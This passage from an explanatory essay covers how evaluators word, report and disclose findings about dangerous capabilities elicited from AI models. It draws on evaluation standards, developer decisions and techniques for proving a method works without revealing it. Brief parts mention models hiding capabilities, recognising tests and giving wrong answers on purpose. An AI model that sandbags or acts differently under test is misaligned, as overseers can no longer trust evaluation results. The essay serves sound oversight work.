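> A programmer with $1,000, two weeks and API access to M without its safeguards could probably get it to complete at least half of these attacks. M completed 16 of 40. In ten of the 24 failures, it finished the attack but then lost the result in a crash or submitted it in the wrong format. If fixing these problems would make at least four of the ten succeed, M would reach half. We did not fix them, but we put the chance of this at 85%.

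When M fails almost everything but indirect signs suggest that it could do better, the evaluators should give a probability and explain what could make the signs misleading:

> There is about a 40% chance that a security expert with M's weights, a month and $10,000 could get M to complete at least half of these attacks. We never got it to complete more than 3. However, the developer made M by fine-tuning a model that completes 24, and M scores above 90% on four of the five component skills we tested. Later training may have removed the ability instead of hiding it. We did not have the weights, so we did not try fine-tuning or adding noise.

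The 40% figure is a judgement, and another team could reasonably say 25% or 60%. A reader who disagrees with it can still use the evidence.

Finally, the search may find nothing:

> A beginner with $500 and ordinary API access is unlikely to get M to complete half of these attacks before the end of June. Four experienced testers with better access and more money tried for six weeks, and their best score was 5 of 40. Using the same methods, they found 16 of 20 capabilities that another team had hidden in test models. We put the chance that a beginner could elicit the capability at about 8%, down from 30% before the search. The range is 2.5% to 16% because we are uncertain about our detection rate. We assume M is no better at hiding capabilities than the test models were. We did not try fine-tuning.

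The evidence supports this short version: "Four experts failed to get M to attack networks in six weeks, and we put the chance that a beginner could do it by June at about 8%." Shortening the finding to "M does not have the capability to attack networks" would treat that 8% chance as zero and apply a finding about beginners to everyone, including someone who steals the weights.

All five findings are about simulated attacks, and evaluators need more evidence before applying them to real ones. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives a biological example of the same gap between test and real use. A model that can spot errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may still be unable to help a user whose experiment has failed. Batalis suggests asking what each evaluation measured and which claims that supports.

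### What reporting standards ask for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each.

Many of the criteria match the parts of the five findings. A report must describe the type of actor, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on during testing and any attempt to bypass them. To get full credit on elicitation, it must also state the time and token limits. Other criteria cover confidence intervals, the results that would make the developer abandon its conclusion, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

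STREAM also calls for reporting which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether the evaluators chose those scores before running the test. In one of its invented examples, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting is strong evidence against the capability. A higher score is only minor evidence for it and calls for more testing. The reasoning is that the test is probably easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that fails it would fail at the real work too.

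That inference depends on good elicitation. Another invented example in STREAM gives a model's average score under three conditions:

| Elicitation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% |
| With extra scaffolding | 52.6% |
| With extra scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five answers | 63.7% |

At a 60% cut-off, the first two results would rule the capability out, but the third wouldn't. A developer who reported only the standard score, even accurately, would reach the wrong conclusion.

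None of STREAM's 28 criteria requires a report to state the chance that the testing would have found the capability, or the probability that an actor could elicit it. The fifth finding therefore goes beyond STREAM. STREAM also grades only the reporting, so a report could receive every point and still be wrong about the model, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge.

The Canadian government's guidance is shorter and covers all kinds of AI evaluations. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department, ISED, asks evaluators to report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It also asks them to say whether a result is about a single attempt or about a user who rewords the same request hundreds of times. In its example of a confidence interval, a model answers 83 of 100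 questions correctly, which gives a range of 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better. Both standards let evaluators keep hazardous details out of public reports.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) argues that developers should publish results with and without safeguards, because some decisions require both sets of results.

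| | Model with safeguards refuses dangerous requests | Model with safeguards often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests without safeguards find no dangerous capability** | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, more capable model |
| **Tests without safeguards find a dangerous capability** | May be safe behind a restricted API, but not with public weights | Not safe to release until the safeguards improve |

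The top row is only as reliable as the search behind it. This matters most for public weights, which people can keep fine-tuning for years. An 8% chance that a beginner could elicit a capability through an API by June may be tolerable, but the search behind that estimate would provide little evidence about what experts could do with the weights over five years.

Testing a model both with and without safeguards can also expose poor elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI's o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests. Fine-tuning the model to stop refusing may have made it worse at the tasks, in which case the score without safeguards understates what the model can do.

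### What audits of practice found

Gringras and Salahshoor examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and programming. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The odds of a paper doing this rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

Of the papers available in full text, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Only 5.6% of papers on models that could use tools reported whether the model had access to any. Just 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, reported every applicable setting. That share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026, but was zero among the 705 papers on education.

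The models were often out of date as well. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the median paper's best model scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. For most papers, Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume the tests took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the gap was only 3.52 points. They also expected papers with negative conclusions to have used weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference.

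Few of these papers are about dangerous capabilities, and developers' own reports have different faults. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The most common problem was that the reports didn't explain how their results led to their conclusions. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI didn't explain why it thought the model was still below its threshold. DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Part of Anthropic's argument was that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

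Stein-Perlman also found signs of poor elicitation. METR had got a score of 0.51 from a version of Claude Sonnet on part of a set of AI research tasks, but Anthropic got only 0.21. Anthropic's score for the next version was 0.24, so the difference between evaluators was ten times the difference between versions. DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when DeepMind recalculated it to allow several attempts. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples therefore show that large errors happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

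Bowen and colleagues found equally uneven practice in early 2025. OpenAI had published results for o1 with and without safeguards, Google had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on, and Anthropic had reported results only for a "low-refusal" version of Claude. Meta had published only one sentence on its chemical, biological and nuclear testing of Llama 3.1, saying it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" without making clear whether safeguards had been on.

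Anthropic is more open about its doubts in some documents. In 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low and began tracking such gaps. For the September 2026 release described in its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, the configuration with looser safeguards. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

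That wording names an actor and a threshold, unlike the vague sentence about capability X. But "some uncertainty" could mean a 5% or a 40% chance of being wrong, and a reader deciding how much protection the model needs would want to know which. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment into eight numbered claims and lists what could undermine it, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This structure makes it easier for an outsider to dispute a particular step.

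### Acting without a method

A developer doesn't need a working method to justify adding safeguards. If p is the probability that the capability is elicitable, L is the expected loss if it is and the developer does nothing, and C is the cost of the safeguards, then the developer should act when

p × L > C.

L already accounts for the chance that nobody tries to cause harm. The rule assumes that the safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they prevent only a fraction r of it, the developer should act when p × r × L > C.

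Suppose the loss L is $500 million, the safeguards would prevent 75% of it, and they cost $20 million, including the value of the harmless work they would block. The table applies the rule to different kinds of evidence, assuming the same loss in each case.

| Evidence | Probability that the capability is elicitable | Expected loss prevented | Add the safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working method | 99% | $371 million | Yes |
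| Partial success | 85% | $319 million | Yes |
| Indirect signs | 40% | $150 million | Yes |
| Nothing found, search with 80% power | 8% | $30 million | Yes |
| Nothing found, search with 95% power | 2% | $8 million | No |

The developer should add safeguards whenever the probability that the capability can be elicited is above 5.3%. An evaluator who has only indirect signs could spend months looking for a working method, and finding one wouldn't change the decision. If the prior is 30%, leaving the safeguards out would be reasonable only after a failed search that had more than about an 87% chance of finding a working method if one existed.

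More searching can still be worthwhile. At a probability of 8%, a search that settled the question would save the developer $20 million in 92% of cases, so it would be worth up to about $18 million. A real search is worth less because it can't settle the question completely.

A working method also helps a developer design the safeguards. If evaluators know which requests elicit the capability, the developer can test a classifier on them. If they know only that some request would work, the developer may have to block the whole subject, which makes C larger.

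L, the loss, is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. If it could be anywhere from $50 million to $5 billion, the probability needed to justify the safeguards could be anywhere from 53% down to 0.5%. If two people state their figures, they can at least see whether they disagree about the model or about the harm.

Developers can more easily measure the burden that safeguards place on legitimate users, and they can reduce it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and passed queries on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the safeguards sometimes caught harmless requests but were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about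 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic also offers vetted organisations the same underlying model with looser safeguards, which reduces the burden on legitimate researchers without loosening the safeguards for everyone.

### Developers that acted on doubt

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed the stricter safeguards, but its policy required them unless it had determined that the model was far enough below the threshold.

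Anthropic did have some evidence. Its fuller report on the decision says that Opus 4 was clearly better at some proxy tasks than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had judged didn't need ASL-3. Anthropic added classifiers to block help with such weapons and used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. It said that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

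OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing prompts that might help somebody make a biological weapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised the classification as an example for other developers. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5's reasoning model, and in 2026 it took a similar approach to cyber capabilities, announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level.

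Anthropic has since changed its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old version tied each capability level to particular safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of these commitments make sense only if other companies match them. The version it adopted in February 2026 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry and requires regular reports on overall risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps the risk reports and has a section on external review.

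Anthropic had already begun to act before settling every capability question. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required one only for models above the threshold.

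Governments can also act before anyone agrees on how serious a finding is. In June 2026, a US directive restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for all customers until the end of the month. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) argues that the finding behind the directive described a combination of model, prompt and task, and that there was no shared scale for how much it added to what other public models could do.

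### When "cannot rule out" means something

Critics can object that "we cannot rule it out" is true of every model. No finite search proves that a capability is absent, so a developer could say the same about a chatbot from 2020, and no test result could prove the developer wrong. People could then use the phrase to justify any restriction or to advertise a model's power.

OpenAI's decision about ChatGPT agent supports the objection. According to Stein-Perlman's *ChatGPT Agent*, the system performed about as well as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the agent differently, since o3's scores were already strong and an agent can do more for a user. But "no definitive evidence" is compatible with a 5% or a 90% probability that a model has the dangerous capability, so the phrase alone doesn't explain why ChatGPT agent needed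 the safeguards and o3 didn't.

The remedy is to name the evidence that raised the probability and say what would lower it again. For model M, a developer could write:

> We are treating M as able to help beginners attack networks because it completed 16 of 40 simulated attacks, up from 4 for our previous model, and 10 of its failures look easy to fix. We will withdraw this classification if M still completes fewer than 20 attacks after we fix those failures and a search with at least 90% power finds no better method. We will also withdraw it if a large trial shows that beginners do no better with M than without it. We will review the decision by 30 June.

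Nobody could write this about the 2020 chatbot, because there would be no such results to cite. Critics can also see from the statement which experiments to run. In its Opus 4 announcement, Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it found that the model was below the threshold, but it didn't say which test results would support that finding.

Outsiders can also check a developer's probabilities over time. If a developer estimates an 8% chance that a capability is elicitable in each of 25 cases, about two should turn out to be elicitable. If people elicit ten, the estimates were too low. A count of zero would be less informative, because people may not have tried to elicit the capabilities.

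Very large losses remain a problem for the decision rule. If L is a pandemic that kills millions, even a tiny probability can justify an expensive safeguard. The rule doesn't necessarily require one for every model, though, because the probability must also be based on evidence, and it may be far below one in a million for a model that can't follow a simple laboratory protocol. A developer can reasonably put inexpensive safeguards, such as refusal training, on every model and keep the expensive ones for models whose test results have raised the probability.

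## What to publish and what to withhold

Once evaluators have worded a finding, they have to decide who can read each part of it. For example, they can publish the claim that a capability can be elicited but share the method for eliciting it only with the developer.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about cryptography that disclosed a finding but withheld the details. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, and the companies later confirmed publicly that the weaknesses exist. The companies didn't name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

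Anthropic had been more open in July, when it published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos had produced. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) describes both attacks, one on a signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Neither HAWK nor the weakened cipher protects much real data, so criminals had little use for the details.

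### The hazards of a method and of a claim

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguishes several ways this can happen.

Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are a data hazard. A working elicitation method is also a data hazard, because anyone with the same access to the model may be able to use it immediately.

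A general idea can be hazardous even without details. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. For example, the idea of building a bomb from nuclear fission might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and demonstrating that it can be done makes imitation more likely. An existence claim is an idea hazard because people learn from it that a search could succeed, even though it doesn't directly help them elicit the capability.

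Drawing attention to public information can also do harm. Evaluators who report that a popular free scaffold was enough to elicit a capability single out one tool among hundreds, even though the tool was already public. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) cites a magazine article about the contents of an al-Qaeda computer. According to the article, the group took up biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly expressed concern that they were simple to produce.

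Secrecy has its own hazards. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable. People who are known to hold a secret can also become targets. In his typology, Bostrom doesn't weigh any of these harms against the benefits of publishing, so evaluators can't decide what to disclose from it alone.

### When the news changes an attacker's plans

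How much an existence claim helps an attacker depends on what the search would cost. Suppose a criminal would gain $50,000 from a capability and thinks there is a 5% chance that a working method is within reach. If a search would find any such method, it would be worth spending up to 5% of $50,000, or $2,500, on the search. A credible announcement that raises the 5% to 90% would raise this limit to $45,000.

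| Cost of the search | Worth it before the news? | Worth it after the news? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Yes | Yes |
| $10,000 | No | Yes |
| $1 million | No | No |

The announcement changes the criminal's decision only in the middle row. At $100 the criminal would have searched on a hunch, and at $1 million they wouldn't search even if certain of success. It also matters little to attackers who already expect to succeed. A criminal who already put the chance of success at 80% would have been willing to spend up to $40,000 without the announcement.

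An announcement can also make the search easier for attackers. If evaluators reveal that fine-tuning on 30 solved exercises was enough to elicit a capability, attackers know where to look. But a finding is hard to use if it doesn't name the actor, the access and the budget. Evaluators could publish a rough upper limit on the budget and keep the exact figure and the type of training for a confidential version.

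By March 2026, Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, had found a way to attack elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and other systems, with a tenth of the quantum computing resources previously needed. That month, Google published the resources the attack required and a cryptographic proof that the design existed, but kept the design secret. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) recounts that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, matched it two months later. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) puts the interval at 63 days. Google's smallest design needed 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. Schrottenloher's needed 1,192 but used about 11% fewer of the most resource-intensive operations.

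Gidney now thinks Google should have published openly. In his view, announcing a solution while refusing to share it attracts people to the problem, and people sometimes find a solution just because they know one exists. His example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Gidney adds that anyone willing to use violence can learn from the announcement whom to threaten.

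It is hard to say how much the announcement itself contributed. Google's team had already published the key technique in a paper on a different algorithm, and Gidney didn't expect the secret to last the year. Schrottenloher was an expert who had co-written a paper on the same kind of attack, so he might have succeeded without the news. The case still suggests that a secret won't last long if its ingredients are public and skilled people are looking for it. A beginner who wants to misuse a model is less skilled, so withholding the method might delay him much longer.

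### The argument over sharing

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, treat results and elicitation techniques as separate hazards. Publishing results could encourage investment in weapons programmes or in tools for oppressing citizens. The paper compares this to the nuclear bomb, whose most important secret in the 1940s was, by one account, that it could work. Publishing elicitation techniques could help a bad actor with similar models, and Shevlane and colleagues advise particular caution over techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to develop. Publishing these would help an attacker most, because they would be the hardest to rediscover.

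They also worry that a company that learns it has fallen behind its rivals might cut back on safety to catch up. One policy they suggest is for developers to tell each other only when a model passes a high capability threshold, and to wait until release to share more. But they don't favour general secrecy. They recommend reporting worrying results to other developers or regulators, sharing risk assessments before release, and demonstrating dangerous capabilities to policymakers.

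Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped start the evaluation team that became METR, argues for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He would share test tasks, results, accounts of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and the details of agent design that are hard to separate from the results. He argues that developers who underestimate their models are likely to spend too little on precautions, and that governments respond largely to evidence of dangerous capabilities. Even a cautious developer can fail if it wrongly assumes that its model can't tell a test from real use.

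The main downside Christiano considers is faster AI development, and his "wild guess" is that the benefits are five to ten times larger. One reason is that the people pushing hardest for progress already know what models can do, so the information mostly reaches people outside the field. Another is that faster progress now uses up easy improvements and so slows progress later, when he thinks time will be more valuable. For work on AI agents, he guesses that speeding up by a day now slows later progress by about half a day, and that a day then is worth about two days now, so the two effects cancel out.

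Christiano says his post isn't a complete or convincing argument. It is mostly about the risk of AI takeover, and one of his reasons may work against him when the worry is misuse. Terrorists and criminals are also mostly outside the AI field, so they might learn as much from a published result as legislators do. His argument is stronger for results than for methods, because a government deciding whether to regulate needs to know that beginners could get help with a weapon, but hardly anyone in it needs the prompt that produces that help.

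The two positions are closer than they seem, and Christiano co-wrote the paper with Shevlane. Both allow evaluators to announce that a model has passed a threshold while withholding a technique that took experts months to find. They conflict mainly over results that would surprise attackers as well as governments. Then evaluators need to ask whether anyone could use the news for protection. Anthropic and OpenAI's announcement passes this test because organisations can switch to newer cryptography without knowing how the attack on the old kind works.

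### Three groups of readers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a biological evaluation by who should see them. The Forum, an industry body, based the tiers on discussions between its member companies and outside experts.

This example of how the tiers work treats rescuing a failing sourdough starter as a dangerous skill. Evaluators test a model called N on 50 written problems about failing starters. Twelve professional bakers get 60% right on average. N gets 22% with ordinary prompts and 70% after fine-tuning on 40 solved cases.

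| Readers | What they would receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The question, the field (food microbiology), the test method in outline, one harmless sample problem, the bakers' experience and average score, the fact that N beat them, and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | A full account of who might misuse the skill and how, the detailed results, and an outline of the fine-tuning |
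| People responsible for guarding against misuse of N, such as its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | The 40 solved cases, the private test problems, and any specific weakness in N's safeguards |

The Forum's experts disagreed about which tier elicitation techniques belong in. Many wanted to publish them, which would help other researchers interpret and reproduce a score, but there was too little agreement to put them in the public tier. As a compromise, evaluators can publish how many hours they spent and the general kind of technique they used. The public might then learn that N's score took 80 hours of work and some extra training.

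The right tier can also depend on the result. Evaluators would normally name N, but not if doing so would point attackers to an unreleased model with a serious weakness. If N is already publicly available, the Forum prefers to name it so that outside experts can help fix the problem. Evaluators can share details of a weakness with more people once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

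If N had stayed at 22% after all the training, some of the experts would want evaluators to publish more. A claim that a model lacks a capability needs outside review, and a list of procedures that didn't work is less useful to an attacker than a procedure that did. But if evaluators always publish full details of failures and only summaries of successes, readers will learn that a summary means the elicitation succeeded. Evaluators can reduce this problem by deciding, before they know the score, what the public version will contain.

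### Embargoes in software security

People who find flaws in software have faced the same choice for decades. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, describe two extremes. Supporters of no disclosure think that publishing a flaw teaches attackers how to exploit it, while supporters of full disclosure think that it lets the public take precautions and pushes companies to fix their products. Most of the field has settled on a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. ISO/IEC 29147 is an international standard for this, and Google's Project Zero team sets strict deadlines. During the embargo, a company can announce that a flaw exists and that an update is coming, without giving the details.

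The compromise works because the details become much less dangerous once users have installed the fix. A developer that runs its model behind an API can similarly add a classifier that blocks the method. But if people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't update their copies, and the method will still work on them after 12 months. The method may also work on similar models from other companies, so evaluators should warn those companies before an embargo ends. There may be no safe date for publishing a method that works on public weights.

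The recent cryptographic weaknesses are slow to fix because they lie in the mathematics, and everyone who uses the affected systems has to switch to different ones. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

Secrecy about the details of the encryption flaws has made it hard for outsiders to judge how serious they are. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies jointly said that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

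Babbush and Neven point out that unfounded claims can also damage a cryptocurrency, because its value depends partly on public confidence. Somebody could hurt an AI company in the same way by falsely claiming that its model helps beginners make weapons. Evaluators therefore have a reason to back up a public claim even when they can't publish the method.

### Checking a result without seeing the method

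Readers who don't have the 40 solved cases can't repeat the fine-tuning that took N to 70%. The evaluators could let an outside inspector repeat it instead. The inspector would read the method, check that none of the test answers appear in the training examples, and run the method on new problems. This can establish that the method works, but everyone else has to trust the inspector's skill and independence. Adding inspectors makes the result more credible but also makes a leak more likely. If each of ten inspectors has an independent 1% chance of leaking the method, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%.

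Inspection also works when evaluators claim that a capability can be elicited but haven't found a method that does it. For example, an inspector can read the transcripts of near misses and judge whether the failures look easy to fix.

A cryptographic commitment lets evaluators prove later that they haven't changed their method. They put the method in a file, add a long random string, and apply a hash function, which turns the file into a short fingerprint. They publish the fingerprint and keep the file private. The random string stops people from identifying the method by guessing likely ones and comparing fingerprints. A commitment must be hiding, meaning the fingerprint reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning nobody can produce a different file with the same fingerprint (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026, *Certified but Private*).

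If the evaluators later release the file, anyone can confirm that it is the one they had when they published the fingerprint. This shows that they had fixed the method by then, but not that it works. Until the release, readers can't tell from the fingerprint whether the file describes a method at all. Evaluators could also publish many fingerprints and release only the file that turned out to be right, so readers need to know how many they published.

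A sceptic can test the method by writing 20 new sourdough problems after the evaluators have sealed the file. The evaluators then send back N's answers. Suppose 14 are right. If N could still solve only 22% of such problems, the chance of getting at least 14 right would be about one in 160,000, so something has clearly improved on ordinary prompting. However, the 95% confidence interval for N's success rate runs from 46% to 88%, so the result doesn't show that N has reached the bakers' 60%. With 100 problems and the same 70% success rate, the interval would begin just above 60%.

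The challenge also can't show who solved the problems. The evaluators might have asked a baker or used a stronger model. The sceptic could rule this out by having N run on a machine that she or the developer controls, but then somebody has to load the secret method onto it. For a dangerous skill, the answers themselves might be hazardous. In that case, the sceptic should choose harmless problems that need the same skills.

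### Publishing a test without its answers

Bricman's hashmarks solve a different problem, which is how to publish a test on a sensitive subject without publishing an answer sheet. They work in four steps:

1. Several experts each write questions and answers. They hash the answers, mixing in the question so that attackers can't prepare one table of hashes for every question.
2. An auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. They answer those they feel confident about and hash their answers in the same way.
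3. The auditor keeps the questions on which enough experts gave matching hashes. The auditor never needs to see a readable answer.
4. The auditor publishes the questions and the hashes. Anyone can now hash a model's answer and see whether it matches.

Matching hashes show that the model's answer is the same as the experts'. But changing a single character changes the whole hash, so the test works only for questions with one short, standard answer, such as the name of a chemical, and can't be used to assess a long plan.

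Attackers can also guess answers and check them against the published hash. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash that takes about a minute to compute on one processor core. Checking a list of 10,000 chemical names would then take about a week, but someone with 1,000 cores could do it in ten minutes. A model can help by suggesting the most likely answers first. Suppose it gives the right answer once in 100 tries. A person who can't recognise the right answer would gain little from this alone, but the published hash lets them check each one. They could check 100 samples in under two hours on one core, with a 63% chance that the right answer is among them.

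Hashmarks also don't stop a developer from reporting a low score for a model that did well, or a model from giving wrong answers on purpose. The readable questions draw attention to sensitive topics. Bricman suggests hiding the serious questions among many that matter less, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions are serious, a model that scores 90% might have answered every serious one wrong.

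### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls have different colours. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. Anna then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would be right half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After enough correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is which colour. Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that practical versions also build confidence through repeated exchanges, which computers carry out.

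In principle, evaluators could use such a proof to show that they know a method, that it matches the fingerprint they published, and that N solved at least 60% of the problems when they used it. This would fill the main gaps left by a commitment and a challenge by showing that the sealed method works and that N itself solved the problems. The evaluators would have to state the claim carefully, because a prompt that contained all the answers could satisfy a loosely worded one. The sceptic should therefore again choose the problems after the evaluators have sealed the method.

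The proof is only as reliable as the software that produces and checks it. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes how the company used bugs in Google's code to forge a proof that seemed to beat Google's on every measure. According to Bischoff, the flawed system would accept a proof that an attack needed none of the resource-intensive operations, though no such attack is possible. Google fixed the code, and the bugs did not invalidate its scientific claims.

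Size is the bigger obstacle for AI models. Zhong and colleagues built a system that proves small changes to a given input won't change a network's classification. It handles networks of up to 2.9 million parameters, produces a proof in about five minutes, and lets a reader check it in ten seconds. Earlier systems handled only networks about 10,000 times smaller. But the larger password-locked models had around 7 billion parameters, roughly 2,400 times as many as the largest network in this study.

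Other researchers have worked on proving that a model processed its input correctly. This is closer to what an evaluator needs, but long tests would still be slow to prove. Even if a proof took only one second per token, proving a hacking test that ran to 10 million tokens would take almost four months.

### What evaluators can do now

For a large model in 2026, the most practical approach combines a commitment, a challenge and an inspector. The evaluators seal the method in a file and publish the file's fingerprint. The inspector writes new problems, then opens the file in private, checks it against the fingerprint, and runs the method on a machine that outsiders can't reach. The inspector then publishes the score and the number of problems. Readers have to trust one inspector instead of the evaluators' account of what they did.

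Even this shows only that the method works, not whether a given actor would find a working method. The inspector could test that by giving a second team the actor's budget and access, but not the method, and seeing whether the team can elicit the capability.

Governments already receive some confidential results, as the US government did with the cryptographic weaknesses. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), developers can also give US national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. The arrangement is voluntary, and the government can't use it to block a release.

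Outside auditors may soon see such results too. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met US officials and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also committed to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

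An auditor checking a secret elicitation method would need the method, a version of the model without safeguards, and staff who can judge the model's answers. Each company hires its own auditor, so readers will also want to know whether the auditor is free to publish a conclusion the company dislikes.
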